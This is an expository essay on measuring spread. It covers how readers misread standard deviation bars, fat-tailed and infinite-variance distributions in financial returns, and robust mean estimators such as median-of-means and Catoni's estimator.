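In a study by Hofman and colleagues, people who saw standard deviation bars came within 15% of the true spread, much closer than the essay would lead one to expect from the general public. But they did not have to interpret the words "standard deviation", because the captions told them where most of 1,000 future slides would land. The result supports showing a range that covers most cases. The study did not test whether people do better with a mean deviation.

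Participants who saw standard deviation bars still offered about three times what the small advantage was worth. When the special boulder averaged 116 metres and won 76% of the time, participants who saw the same bars made offers and estimates close to the correct ones. People may therefore overvalue small effects less because they misread the spread than because of how they treat odds slightly better than even.

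Hofman and colleagues could only guess whether experts would make the same mistakes. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, with three randomised experiments on medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Charts that showed only the precision of the average led these experts to significantly overestimate treatment effects. Also showing the spread of individual outcomes made their judgements more accurate and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the results.

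### What students think the bars mean

Stoczynski, Zis and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, analysed answers from 3,506 students at more than 40 American institutions. The students saw a bar chart with unlabelled error bars and described in their own words what information the bars gave. About 19% said they did not know. The researchers coded the answers that mentioned a type or purpose of error bar, and 27% of those codes were for the standard deviation and 25% for the range from lowest to highest value.

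The bars had no label, so "range" was not strictly a wrong answer. But reading a standard deviation bar as the range is a serious error, because about a third of the values in a normal distribution lie outside it. Only 34% of the students recognised that a different chart, with averages and no error bars, did not show variability.

That last figure is evidence against the simplest remedy, which is to leave out the spread. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) lists reasons why communicators do this, including the fear of confusing readers or making data look questionable. Without the spread, readers have to imagine the distribution, and may imagine it wrongly.

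### Changing the name or the number

In *edge.org asks famous scientists what scientific concept to throw out*, the biostatistician Leek (2014) complained that anyone who wants to retire a major idea should say what to use instead. Taleb's proposal at least does this, though Leek did not discuss it. Another contributor wanted researchers to look at variances and give averages a rest, and Leek replied that they should add the variance and keep the mean.

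The mean deviation has a descriptive name, but its abbreviation, MAD, can also stand for the median absolute deviation. When the statistician Andrew Gelman joked about Taleb's essay on his blog, without arguing for or against it, a reader called the preference for MAD "motherhood and apple pie" and recommended dividing it by 0.6745 to match the standard deviation of normal data. That is the factor for the median absolute deviation, whereas Taleb means the mean deviation, for which the factor is 0.80.

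Software can lead to the same mistake. *Scaling factor for MAD_SD in rstanarm*, a discussion among users of that statistics package, explains that R's mad() function multiplies the median absolute deviation by 1.4826 by default. For Taleb's five temperature changes, mad() returns 11.9, while the mean deviation is 10.8. Writing "average distance from the mean" in full avoids the problem.

Dropping the standard deviation from reports would also cause problems for people other than those who derive limit theorems, because anyone who wants the spread of a total or wants to combine the results of several studies still needs variances. On the Win-Vector Blog, Mount agrees with Taleb that people should not choose a measure out of habit, but holds that the choice should depend on the intended use. Following Leek's advice and reporting both numbers would serve either use, and readers could take a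 ratio well above 1.25 as a sign of long tails.

### Quartiles and ranges

For lopsided data, neither the standard deviation nor the mean deviation is enough to describe the spread. *Mean and standard deviation or median and quartiles?* (2020) gives an invented example of 13 hospital patients. Ten stayed between 3 and 21 days, and the other three stayed 27, 38 and 62 days. The mean is 19 days and the standard deviation is 15.8. A reader who applies the rule for normal distributions will conclude that about 95% of stays last between −13 and 51 days. The mean deviation is 11.1 days, so two mean deviations below the mean is also a negative stay.

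The median is 13 days and the quartiles are 10 and 24, so half the patients stay between 10 and 24 days, and the longer stays are more spread out than the shorter ones. Reporting only the difference between the quartiles, 14 days, would lose this. But a hospital that planned its beds from the median would allow 13 days for each of the 13 patients, or 169 days in total, when they need 247. A reader also can't tell from the quartiles that one patient stayed for 62 days.

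Reporting the lowest and highest values would include that patient, and a range is easy to understand. But the range depends heavily on sample size. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux (2007), in *Error bars in experimental biology*, illustrate this with samples of 3, 10 and 30 that have the same mean and standard deviation but increasingly wide ranges. For normal data, the range averages 1.7σ, 3.1σ and 4.1σ in samples of these sizes. Two studies of the same population can therefore report very different ranges just because one is larger.

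### Teaching the definition

The remaining option is to keep the standard deviation and explain it better, but ordinary courses do not seem to be enough. *Exploring the practicing-connections hypothesis* describes students who had learned about means, standard deviations, histograms and significance tests. When they judged whether an intervention with chocolate had worked, they did not take both the mean and the standard deviation into account. This was true across courses in three departments with five instructors. Stoczynski and colleagues likewise found no difference between introductory and upper-level courses in how students described error bars.

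A better picture may help more than a better definition. In *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, 24 students interviewed about confidence intervals held an average of 4.6 misconceptions each. By the end of the interview, after they had seen "cat's eye" intervals, which are widest where the values are most plausible, the average had fallen to 2.0. No comparison group had the same interview without the new picture, so some of the improvement may have come from an hour of thinking about the subject.

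## Fat tails: infinite variance and unstable estimates

The third objection to the standard deviation is that a single new observation can change it drastically, so even someone who knows exactly what it means can badly misjudge risk. This objection mainly concerns power laws. A quantity has a power-law tail if the probability of exceeding a large value x falls roughly as 1/x^α, where α is the tail exponent. With α = 3, doubling x divides the probability by about 8, however large x already is. For a normal distribution, going from two standard deviations to four divides it by about 700, and going from four to eight divides it by about 50 billion.

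### Which moments exist

The Pareto distribution, with P(X > x) = 1/x^α for x of at least 1, is the simplest example. Its density is αx^(−α−1), so the moment of order p is

E[Xᵖ] = ∫₁^∞ xᵖ · αx^(−α−1) dx = α/(α − p) if p < α

and infinite if p is α or more. To see why, divide the range into the stretches from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Each stretch contributes 2^(p−α) times as much to the moment as the one before. For the second moment with α = 3, every stretch adds half as much as the last, and the total is finite. With α = 2 every stretch adds the same amount, and with α = 1.5 each adds 1.41 times as much as the last, so the total has no limit.

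Whether a moment is finite depends only on the far tail, so the rule holds for any distribution with a power-law tail, whatever the shape of its centre. If the tail exponent α is 1 or less, there is no finite mean deviation. Between 1 and 2, the mean deviation is finite but the variance is infinite. Between 2 and 4, the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite. Student's t distribution has a tail exponent equal to its degrees of freedom, so with three degrees of freedom it falls in this last group. Its variance is 3 and its mean deviation is 2√3/π ≈ 1.10, so its standard deviation is π/2 ≈ 1.57 times its mean deviation. For t distributions, this ratio rises to 1.85 at α = 2.5 and 3.4 at α = 2.1, and it grows without bound as α falls towards 2.

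### Infinite variance in a finite sample

A sample from a distribution with infinite variance still has a finite variance, because any finite list of numbers does, but the sample variance does not converge to a finite value as the sample grows.

The largest of n observations is typically about n^(1/α), the level that one observation in n exceeds. Squared and divided by n, it contributes about n^(2/α − 1) to the sample variance, which grows with n if α is below 2. In long samples, the typical sample variance grows at the same rate, so ten times as much data multiplies it by about 2.2 if α is 1.5 and by 1.5 if α is 1.7.

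The sample variance grows in jumps. It drifts down between extreme observations, because n rises proportionally faster than the sum of squares, and then one huge observation raises it sharply. Larger samples don't dilute these observations. As n grows, the average ratio of the sum of squares to its largest term approaches 2/(2 − α), which is only about 6.7 for α = 1.7.

### Between 2 and 4

If α is between 2 and 4, the sample variance does settle, but slowly. The squares of the observations have a tail exponent of α/2, which is between 1 and 2, and the rule for averages of such quantities gives an error that shrinks like

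n^(2/α − 1)

The Pareto distribution gives an intuitive reason for this rate. The share of its second moment that comes from values above x is x^(2−α). If x is n^(1/α), the level exceeded on average once in n observations, that share is n^(2/α − 1), the same expression as for the error. The error therefore shrinks only as fast as the part of the variance that a sample of n is unlikely to contain.

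The sample mean deviation is an average of absolute deviations, which have finite variance when α is above 2, so its error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. The table shows how many times larger the sample must be to make each estimate ten times as accurate.

| Tail exponent α | Sample variance | Sample mean deviation |
|---|---|---|
| above 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3.5 | 215 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 |
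| 2.5 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 2.2 | 100 billion | 100 |
| 1.5 | never settles | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | never settles | 1 million |
| 1.1 | never settles | 100 billion |

The mean deviation at tail exponent α has the same difficulty as the variance at 2α. Using absolute values instead of squares therefore moves the problem to fatter tails but does not remove it.

For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, one value in a thousand lies more than 12.9 from the centre. These values account for 17% of the variance and 1.8% of the mean deviation. In a normal distribution, the most extreme thousandth accounts for 1.3% of the variance. More than a third of samples of 1,000 from the t distribution contain no value more than 12.9 from the centre, and their variances average 17% below the true variance. These samples also make the tails look thinner than they are, because their ratio of standard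 deviation to mean deviation is about 1.46 instead of 1.57.

### Cotton prices and the Dow stocks

In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), Mandelbrot proposed that changes in market prices have infinite variance. He computed the average squared daily change in the price of cotton, starting in 1900 and adding one day at a time. The average was still moving erratically after about 1,300 days. He then plotted how often changes exceeded each size, using daily prices from 1900 to 1905, a daily index from 1944 to 1958, and monthly prices from 1880 to 1940. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curves had nearly the same shape but different positions. A stable law with α = 1.7 fitted them well.

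The erratic second moment is weaker evidence of infinite variance than it seems. It rules out a normal distribution with constant variance, but a distribution with α = 3, which has finite variance, also produces jumps that take a very long time to average out. Unlike α = 3, α = 1.7 would produce a steady upward trend, by a factor of about 1.5 for each tenfold increase in the data, but 1,300 days are too few to separate that trend from the jumps. The matching shapes of the daily and monthly distributions are better evidence, because a stable law predicts that they differ only in scale. Mandelbrot judged the match by eye, "in the absence of accurate statistical tests", and accepted that many economic series have far fewer outliers.

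The economist Eugene Fama tested the idea on shares in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* (1965), using daily changes in the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, with 1,200 to 1,700 days for each, mostly from 1957 to 1962. He estimated α in three ways. Graphs of the tails gave an average between 1.87 and 1.94. The growth of the sample variance gave 1.73, but estimates for American Tobacco ranged from 0.46 to 18.54, depending on where the calculation started and stopped. The third method used the rule that, under a stable law, the distance between two chosen percentiles of n-day changes grows like n^(1/α). Comparing changes over 4, 9 and 16 days with one-day changes gave an average of 1.93.

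Fama concluded that α was close to 2 but below it, so the variance was infinite. He considered only a normal distribution and a stable law with infinite variance, and his conclusion depends on that restriction. The third method cannot rule out a distribution with fat tails and a finite variance. If daily changes are independent and follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the distance between the quartiles is 2.43 times as large for four-day totals as for single days. Fama's formula then gives α = 1.56, although the true tail exponent is 3 and the variance is finite. With the 2nd and 98th percentiles, the formula gives 1.96. An average of 1.93 is therefore compatible with a finite variance. Nine of the 30 stocks also had averages above 2, which no stable law allows, so if Fama is right, those averages must be due to estimation error.

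### Exponents near 3

Much larger data sets moved the estimate upwards. *Inverse cubic law for the distribution of stock price variations* (1998) used 40 million data points from a record of every trade on three major US stock markets in 1994 and 1995, and found a power-law exponent well outside the range of the stable laws. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a review, cites a 2001 study that estimated exponents of 3.10 for gains and 2.84 for losses in five-minute share returns, and another review from 2001 that gave a range of 2 to 5. According to *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025), estimates from other markets and at other time intervals have also been consistently around 3, which led the economist Xavier Gabaix and colleagues to speak of a universal cubic law.

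*Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) applies a method based on record values to daily changes in the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025, and the results are also consistent with an exponent of 3.

If α is about 3, Mandelbrot was wrong that the variance is infinite but right that the second moment is erratic, since estimates of the variance converge at the slow rate in the table.

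To show how much can depend on one day, Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, took 43 economic series and calculated the share of the sum of fourth powers of daily changes that came from the single largest change. With 10,000 normal observations, the share would be about 0.6%.

| Series | Years of data | Share of the fourth moment from one day |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 94% |
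| S&P 500 | 56 | 79% |
| Crude oil | 26 | 79% |
| Nikkei | 23 | 72% |
| Copper | 48 | 5% |
| Gold | 35 | 4% |
| Wheat | 49 | 2% |

The largest day's share of the sum of fourth powers averages 23% across the 43 series. It exceeds half in seven of them and is below a tenth in 19, so the most extreme cases are not typical. With a tail exponent of 3, the sum of fourth powers in a long series is on average four times its largest term, so the largest day should supply at least a quarter of the total on average. Taleb's figures are therefore consistent with exponents of about 3 or a little higher.

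These figures describe the fourth moment, which determines how accurately the variance can be estimated, and not the variance itself. Taleb also gives the kurtosis of each series, which is the fourth moment divided by the square of the variance and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The daily kurtosis of the S&P 500 is 38.2, and the largest move, almost certainly the crash of 19 October 1987, supplies 79% of the fourth moment. Over about 14,000 trading days, this implies that the move was about 25 standard deviations and supplies only about 5% of the variance. For silver, the largest day supplies about 11% of the variance. One day in half a century can therefore change the estimated variance noticeably, and it makes any standard error calculated for that estimate almost useless.

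### Why the exponent is hard to estimate

The most common method for estimating α is the Hill estimator, which averages ln(x/r) over the k observations beyond a chosen cutoff r. For an exact power law, that average is 1/α in the long run, so its reciprocal estimates α. If the observations are independent, the standard error is about α/√k. With α = 3 and 25 observations in the tail, it is 0.6, and a 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 4.2. This interval does not exclude an infinite variance, which occurs when α is 2 or less, even though collecting 25 observations takes ten years if the tail is the most extreme 1% of days. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* notes that share returns are not independent over time, which makes the estimates even less precise.

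The estimate of α depends on the cutoff as much as on the number of observations. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) warns that different cutoffs may lead to different exponents, and that their stability may vary considerably between markets, assets and time intervals. Taleb's 43 series illustrate this. For an exact power law, the average size of the moves beyond a threshold K is Kα/(α − 1). Gains beyond 5 mean deviations average 6.5, which implies α = 4.3. Beyond 10 they average 13.9, which implies 3.6, and beyond 20 they average 35.9, which implies 2.3. Only six gains lie beyond 20. A higher cutoff is closer to the part of the distribution that determines α, but leaves less data to estimate it from.

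A sample can also make a tail look heavier or lighter than it is. Student's t with three degrees of freedom has a tail exponent of 3, but the slope of its tail on a log-log graph is only 2.1 at the value that 5% of observations exceed, 2.7 at the 1% point and 2.9 at the 0.1% point. For a stable law with α above about 1.5, the graph starts too steep, so moderate samples give an exponent that is too high. Fama calculated that with α = 1.8, the true slope appears only in the outermost 0.11% of each tail, which is one or two observations per tail in a sample of 1,500. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* gives the consequence for the Hill estimator in its title: "tail index > 2 does not exclude the Levy-stable regime".

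This uncertainty affected a comparison in *Excluding Sum Stable Distributions as an Explanation of Second Moment Condition Failure* (Annaert, De Ceuster and Hodgson, 2005). For the same Australian shares, estimates of the stable exponent suggested that the variance might be infinite, while the Hill estimates were above 2 for every share. The ambiguity diminishes as samples grow. With α = 1.9, the true slope of a stable law appears in the outermost 0.05% of each tail, which is 20,000 observations in a sample of 40 million. Larger samples are the main reason to trust the later estimates above 2 more than Fama's.

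Even establishing that a tail follows a power law is difficult. Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, explain why popular methods have surprising trouble telling power-law tails from exponential ones, and why the distinction needs particularly large samples. For example, the Laplace distribution has exponential tails and finite moments of every order, while Student's t with three degrees of freedom has power-law tails. Yet one value in a hundred lies beyond 3.3 standard deviations for the Laplace and 3.4 for the t distribution. The difference becomes obvious only at one value in a thousand, where the distances are 4.9 and 7.5.

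α also seems to change with the time interval. Daily returns can appear to have infinite variance while weekly or monthly returns from the same market appear to have finite variance. Independent returns with an exact power-law tail cannot behave like this, because their sums have the same tail exponent as the individual returns. Grabchak and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Do financial returns have finite or infinite variance?*, suggest that returns follow a power law over a wide range but not without limit, since markets have mechanisms that restrict price movements.

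They simulated this with a symmetric Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, starting at 0.5 and cut off at 70. The cutoff makes the variance finite, so sums must eventually approach a normal distribution. But a stable law with infinite variance approximated sums of 50 terms well. It was visibly bad at 300 terms, and the normal approximation became very good only at about 1,000.

The variance of this truncated distribution is 8.1. Raising the cutoff from 70 to 140 would increase the variance to 11.8, although only about one value in 2,600 would lie between the two cutoffs. About two-thirds of samples of 1,000 would contain no such value. The variance is finite, but its size depends on a cutoff that one can seldom determine from the data.

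A distribution with α = 3 can create a similar impression without any cutoff, because sums of draws from it follow the power law only so far out in the tail that a few hundred monthly returns rarely reach it.

### Changing volatility

Fat tails do not require a fat-tailed source of randomness. Suppose each day's return is σₜZ, where Z is normal with variance 1 and the day's standard deviation σₜ varies independently of Z. The moments then multiply:

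E[|return|ᵖ] = E[σₜᵖ] · E[|Z|ᵖ]

The kurtosis is 3E[σₜ⁴]/E[σₜ²]², which exceeds 3 whenever σₜ varies. Clark (1971) proposed an explanation of this kind for cotton futures, the market Mandelbrot had studied. In this model, prices evolve at different speeds on different days, so price changes follow a mixture of normal distributions instead of a stable law.

Mandelbrot had already objected that a mixture of two normal distributions, one of them rare and wide, could not explain the behaviour of the sample moments, and that adding more would destroy the model's simplicity. Fama similarly complained that a mixture of normals can represent any distribution, "no matter how wild", if one assumes enough short-lived changes.

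Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is itself a mixture of normal distributions, with a random variance equal to 3 divided by the sum of the squares of three independent standard normal variables. Without the dates of daily returns, we therefore cannot tell whether they come from a constant t distribution or from normal distributions with changing variances. The equation for the moments also shows that returns have a finite moment of order p only if volatility does. Consistent with this, *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) found that volatility and returns had power-law tails with the same exponent, both for the S&P 500 and for two shares, one among the largest companies in the index and the other among the smallest.

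The order of the days can help to decide between the explanations. Economists often use a model in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and today's squared return:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + a·rₜ² + b·σ²ₜ

Averaging both sides gives a long-run variance of ω/(1 − a − b), which is finite only if a + b is less than 1. The fourth moment is finite only if 3a² + 2ab + b² is less than 1. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.89, the latter sum is 1.0001, so the tail exponent is just under 4. With b = 0.90, the exponent is 2 and the variance is infinite. A change of 0.01 in b, which analysts must estimate from squared returns, therefore covers the whole range of tail exponents in dispute for markets. This supports Taleb's objection that such models depend on squares, which are themselves unstable.

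The boundary case is plausible. Antypas, Koundouri and Kourogenis (2013), in *Aggregational Gaussianity and barely infinite variance in financial returns*, start from evidence that shocks to short-term volatility are so persistent that the long-run variance is infinite. They argue that returns over long periods can still be nearly normal. When returns are independent, this can also happen at exactly α = 2, where sums approach the normal distribution even though the variance is infinite.

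Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, by contrast, discusses "pseudo-stochastic volatility", the appearance of changing volatility in data from an unchanging power law. For example, suppose each trading day's value is drawn independently from Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and the root mean square is calculated for each month of 21 days. In about four months out of five, no value lies beyond ±5.8, and the root mean square is about 1.4. In the other months, a single day typically raises it to 1.9 or more. Someone who saw only the monthly figures would report calm and turbulent periods, though the distribution was the same throughout.

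But in this experiment a turbulent month does not change the odds for the next one, which has the same one-in-five chance of being turbulent. In real markets, large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction. *A Multifractal Model of Asset Returns*, which builds on Mandelbrot's work, therefore includes long-lasting dependence in the absolute size of price changes while allowing the changes themselves to be uncorrelated. It also does not require infinite variance. Fama's tests for dependence could not have settled whether the sizes of changes are related. He looked for correlation between one day's changes and those of later days and found none above 0.123 in absolute value, but changes can be uncorrelated even when their absolute sizes are correlated.

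Taleb's table contains a hint of clustering. If daily returns were independent, the kurtosis minus 3 would be divided by the number of days added together. For the S&P 500, the kurtosis would fall from 38.2 for one day to 6.5 for ten days and 3.5 for 66. Taleb reports 7.7 and 5.1. He interprets the slow decline as evidence that returns don't become normal when added, but lasting changes in volatility would also slow it. He also plots the mean deviation of each series in one period against the next and finds that one predicts the other. This could be due to clustering, or to some of the 43 series always varying more than others.

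A constant power law can therefore explain the tails and some of the apparent changes in volatility, but not the clustering. Changing volatility can explain both the tails and the clustering, provided volatility has a fat tail. The difference matters to forecasters because, in the model above, tomorrow's variance is finite and depends on recent returns even when the long-run variance is infinite.

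### Does it matter whether the variance is finite?

In an earlier paper on Mandelbrot's hypothesis, Fama warned that if the true variance is infinite, the sample variance is "probably a meaningless measure of dispersion". Taleb thinks the distinction between finite and infinite variance matters much less in practice, and Grabchak and Samorodnitsky cite him as a dissenter on this point. According to the 2008 paper, a finite variance is necessary but far from sufficient for the usual methods to work.

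He is right near the boundary, as Pareto distributions with α = 2.1 and α = 1.9 show. A sample of n observations contains roughly the values up to the level that one observation in n exceeds. With α = 2.1, those values contribute about 6 to the second moment when n is a thousand and about 10 when n is a million, while the true second moment is 21. With α = 1.9, they contribute about 8 and 20, and the true second moment is infinite. Nobody could tell from these figures which of the two would eventually stop rising. Although the variance is finite when α = 2.1, more than half of the second moment is still missing after a million observations.

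The argument weakens as α rises further above 2. At α = 3, the missing share of the variance is 10% after a thousand observations and 1% after a million, so more data does help. A finite variance also limits how much more data is needed to estimate a mean than in the normal case, while an infinite variance does not. If the evidence for exponents near 3 is sound, most share prices are in this finite-variance range. Their variance is meaningful, but people know it less accurately than the standard formulas suggest.

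Degiannakis, Filis and colleagues (2022), in *Superkurtosis*, found that in intraday trading, risk measures that assume finite higher moments materially understate potential losses, by an amount that grows exponentially with trading frequency. Because this result concerns higher moments, not just the variance, it supports Taleb's warning that a finite variance is not enough more than it supports the view that it does not matter which moments exist.

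Taleb recommends the mean deviation whenever α is above 1. His case is strong for α around 3, where the mean deviation converges at the ordinary rate and the standard deviation does not, but it weakens as α approaches 1. For a Pareto distribution, the mean deviation is 2.3 at α = 1.5, 7.0 at α = 1.2, 15.7 at α = 1.1 and 34.4 at α = 1.05. Near α = 1.1, an error of 0.05 in the exponent can double it, and Taleb reports that estimates of α for economic variables are typically wrong by more than 1.

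When α = 1.1, about 53% of the mean comes from values so rare that a sample of 1,000 probably won't contain them. For a sample of a million, the figure is still 28%. The sample mean is therefore usually too low, and so is the mean deviation measured from it. At α = 1, the true mean and mean deviation are both infinite, although any sample still gives finite estimates of them. Taleb concedes in a footnote that the mean deviation works better than the variance but contains no information on rare events.

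## Estimating a mean from fat-tailed data

Even for data that look nothing like a normal distribution, whether the variance is finite affects how accurately anyone can estimate the mean. If it is finite, some estimators do almost as well on fat-tailed data as the plain average does on normal data. If it is infinite, no estimator can do so in general. The plain average does much worse on fat-tailed data than the best estimators because it occasionally makes large errors.

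### The plain average in the worst case

Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the average of n independent observations, says that the error is at most

σ/√(nδ)

except with probability δ. For 100,000 observations and a failure probability of one in a million, that is 3.2σ, further than most single observations lie from the mean. For normal data the corresponding error is only 0.0155σ.

The larger figure is nearly exact for some distributions, as Catoni (2010) showed in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*. One example is the three-point distribution that attains Chebyshev's bound, when its outer values lie 316,000σ above and below the mean and have a combined probability of 10⁻¹¹. A sample of 100,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of containing one of these values, which would move the average by 3.2σ.

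The plain average is hard to beat on mean squared error, which is σ²/n for every distribution with variance σ². Catoni notes that no estimator has a smaller worst-case mean squared error if normal distributions are among the possibilities. The average's weakness matters to people who need protection against rare errors, for example because they compare many estimates at once. In Catoni's example, choosing 10 parameters out of 100 means choosing among 17 trillion models. To be 95% sure that no estimate is badly wrong, someone making that choice needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each.

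### Median-of-means

A remedy that goes back to work by Nemirovsky and Yudin in 1983 has three steps:

1. Split the data into k blocks of equal size.
2. Average each block.
3. Take the median of the k averages.

The proof in Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), a survey called *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, is short. Each block has n/k observations, so its average has a standard deviation of σ√(k/n). By Chebyshev's inequality, it errs by more than twice that with probability at most 1/4. The median can err by more than 2σ√(k/n) only if at least half the blocks do. On average at most a quarter of them do, and the blocks are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of independent events can exceed its expected value, gives a probability of at most

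exp(−2k(1/2 − 1/4)²) = e^(−k/8)

For a failure probability of one in a million, k must be at least 8 ln(1,000,000) = 110.5. With 111 blocks of 900 observations (and 100 left over), each block average has a standard deviation of σ/30, so the error is at most 0.067σ, which is 47 times smaller than the bound for the plain average. In Catoni's worst case, the one extreme value moves its block's average by 351σ, but the other 110 averages are exactly right, so the median is too.

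With k = 8 ln(1/δ), the general bound is σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n). Reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises this bound by 41% but multiplies the Chebyshev bound for the plain average by 32. Statisticians call estimators with such slowly growing errors sub-Gaussian, because the average of normal data behaves the same way.

For everyday purposes, the plain average is often the better choice. Its Chebyshev bound is smaller than the median-of-means bound whenever δ is above about 0.6%. At δ = 5%, the bound is 4.5σ/√n for the plain average and 9.8σ/√n for median-of-means. Lugosi and Mendelson also report that, if the third moment is finite and the number of blocks grows slowly enough, median-of-means has π/2 times the variance of the plain average in large samples, so it needs 57% more data for the same typical error. *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under ℓp Norms*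 (2026) studies quantities with many components, and for expected error in straight-line distance it uses a single block, which is the plain average.

### Catoni's estimator and the best constant

The plain average is the number y for which the deviations Xᵢ − y add up to zero, so each observation pulls on it in proportion to its distance. Catoni weakened the pull of distant observations by solving

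Σψ(s(Xᵢ − y)) = 0

where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). For small x, ψ(x) is close to x, so ordinary observations count almost as before. In the example of 100,000 observations, the best value of s is about 0.017/σ. An observation 316,000σ away then counts as if it were 970σ away, and it moves the estimate by 0.01σ instead of 3.2σ.

Catoni chose the logarithm so that e^ψ(x) is never more than 1 + x + x²/2. The average of e^ψ therefore has a limit that depends only on the mean and the variance of the data, however fat the tails. Since the observations are independent, the averages multiply, and Markov's inequality applied to the product gives an error of roughly

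sσ²/2 + ln(1/ε)/(sn)

except with probability ε on each side. The first term grows with s and the second shrinks. The best compromise is s = √(2 ln(1/ε)/n)/σ, which makes the error about σ√(2 ln(1/ε)/n). With ε at half of one in a million, the exact version of this bound is 0.017σ, only 10% above the figure for normal data. For small failure probabilities no estimator can improve on the factor √2, because normal distributions also have finite variance.

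Choosing s requires σ or an upper limit for it. *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ* (Lee and Valiant, 2020) gives an estimator that achieves the factor √2 and requires neither. The estimator starts from a median-of-means guess and discards a fraction of each observation in proportion to its squared distance from the guess, up to the whole observation. The constant of proportionality is chosen so that the discarded fractions add up to ln(1/δ)/3, which is equivalent to 4.6 observations out of 100,000 when δ is one in a million. The guess replaces the discarded part of each observation.

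A trimmed mean also works. In the version that Lugosi and Mendelson analyse, one half of the data determines an upper and a lower limit. The estimate is the average of the other half, with any value outside the limits replaced by the nearer limit. The table gives the guarantees for n = 100,000 and a failure probability of one in a million.

| Estimator | Error at most | Must be known or chosen beforehand |
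|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.2σ | nothing |
| Trimmed mean | 0.16σ | δ |
| Median-of-means | 0.067σ | δ |
| Catoni | 0.017σ | δ and a limit on σ |
| Lee and Valiant | close to 0.017σ, in the limit of large n and small δ | δ |
| Plain average, normal data | 0.0155σ | that the data are normal |

These guarantees are for the worst distribution, and differences in practice are usually smaller. Catoni tested the new estimators on mixtures of two or three normal distributions, with samples of 100 to 2,000, and in some cases they made confidence intervals more than 25% narrower.

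Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, calculated exactly how much it costs not to know the shape of the distribution. Fix an error Δ and let the sample grow. For the best possible estimator, the worst-case probability of a larger error falls like e^(−rn), with

r = ½ ln(1 + Δ²/σ²)

For normal data and the plain average, r is Δ²/(2σ²). If Δ is a tenth of σ, the two rates differ by half a percent, so someone who knows only that the variance is finite needs half a percent more data. If Δ equals σ, they need 44% more. Finite variance is therefore a much stronger condition than the plain average's poor performance suggests.

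### Choosing the failure probability first

All the estimators in the table except the plain average depend on δ. A guarantee at δ = 1% takes 37 blocks and one at δ = one in a million takes 111, so two people can report different estimates of the mean from the same data.

Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues proved in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015) that this is unavoidable if the variance is known only to be finite. To see why, suppose a large sample contains 30 rare events, and consider an estimator whose errors stay within the normal-style limit of √(2 ln(2/δ)) standard deviations.

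If the expected number of events is 30, the standard deviation is about 5.5, and a count of exactly 30 has a probability of 7.3%. Under a guarantee at δ = 5%, the estimator can give an answer below 15 with a probability of at most 5%. It can therefore do so in at most 69% of the samples with 30 events, and must answer 15 or more in at least 31% of them. If the expected number is 1, a count of 30 has a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻³³. A guarantee at δ = 10⁻³⁴ then allows an answer of 14 or more in at most 7% of the samples with 30 events. No estimator can satisfy both requirements, because samples with 30 events have the same distribution in both cases.

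Devroye and colleagues also found that one estimator can serve a wide range of δ if the variance is known to within a constant factor, the distribution is known to be symmetric, or a moment of order above 2 is bounded relative to σ.

### When the variance is infinite

If only a moment of some order p between 1 and 2 is finite, the p-th root of the absolute central moment of that order, m, takes the place of σ. Devroye and colleagues give a simple argument that limits the accuracy of every estimator. They consider two quantities that are 0 except with a small probability q, when one is c and the other is −c, so their means are qc and −qc. If q = ln(1/δ)/n, a sample of n contains only zeros with a probability of about δ. The estimator must then give the same answer for both quantities, so it is wrong by at least qc for at least one of them.

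Since q is small, qcᵖ is about mᵖ, so c is about m/q^(1/p). The unavoidable error is therefore about

m · (ln(1/δ)/n)^(1 − 1/p)

The error bound shrinks like 1/√n for p = 2 and like 1/n^(1/3) for p = 1.5. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi showed in *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) that median-of-means achieves this rate up to a constant factor. They needed the result for a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts and must rely on many estimates at once.

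*Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) gives a short proof. Variances of independent quantities add exactly. The von Bahr–Esseen inequality is a weaker rule for absolute moments of order between 1 and 2, under which the moment of a sum is at most twice the total for its parts. Markov's inequality then limits the error of each block's average, and the median of those averages can be far off only if at least half of them are. Computing the estimate requires the number of blocks but not p or m. For p = 1.5 and the same 100,000 observations in 111 blocks, the error is at most 0.41m. The same inequality applied to the plain average gives a bound of 342m.

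Median-of-means again improves on the plain average in the rare, large errors. For a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the typical error of the plain average already shrinks like n^(1/α − 1). Since moments of every order below α are finite, the guaranteed rate for median-of-means comes arbitrarily close to this rate but is no faster.

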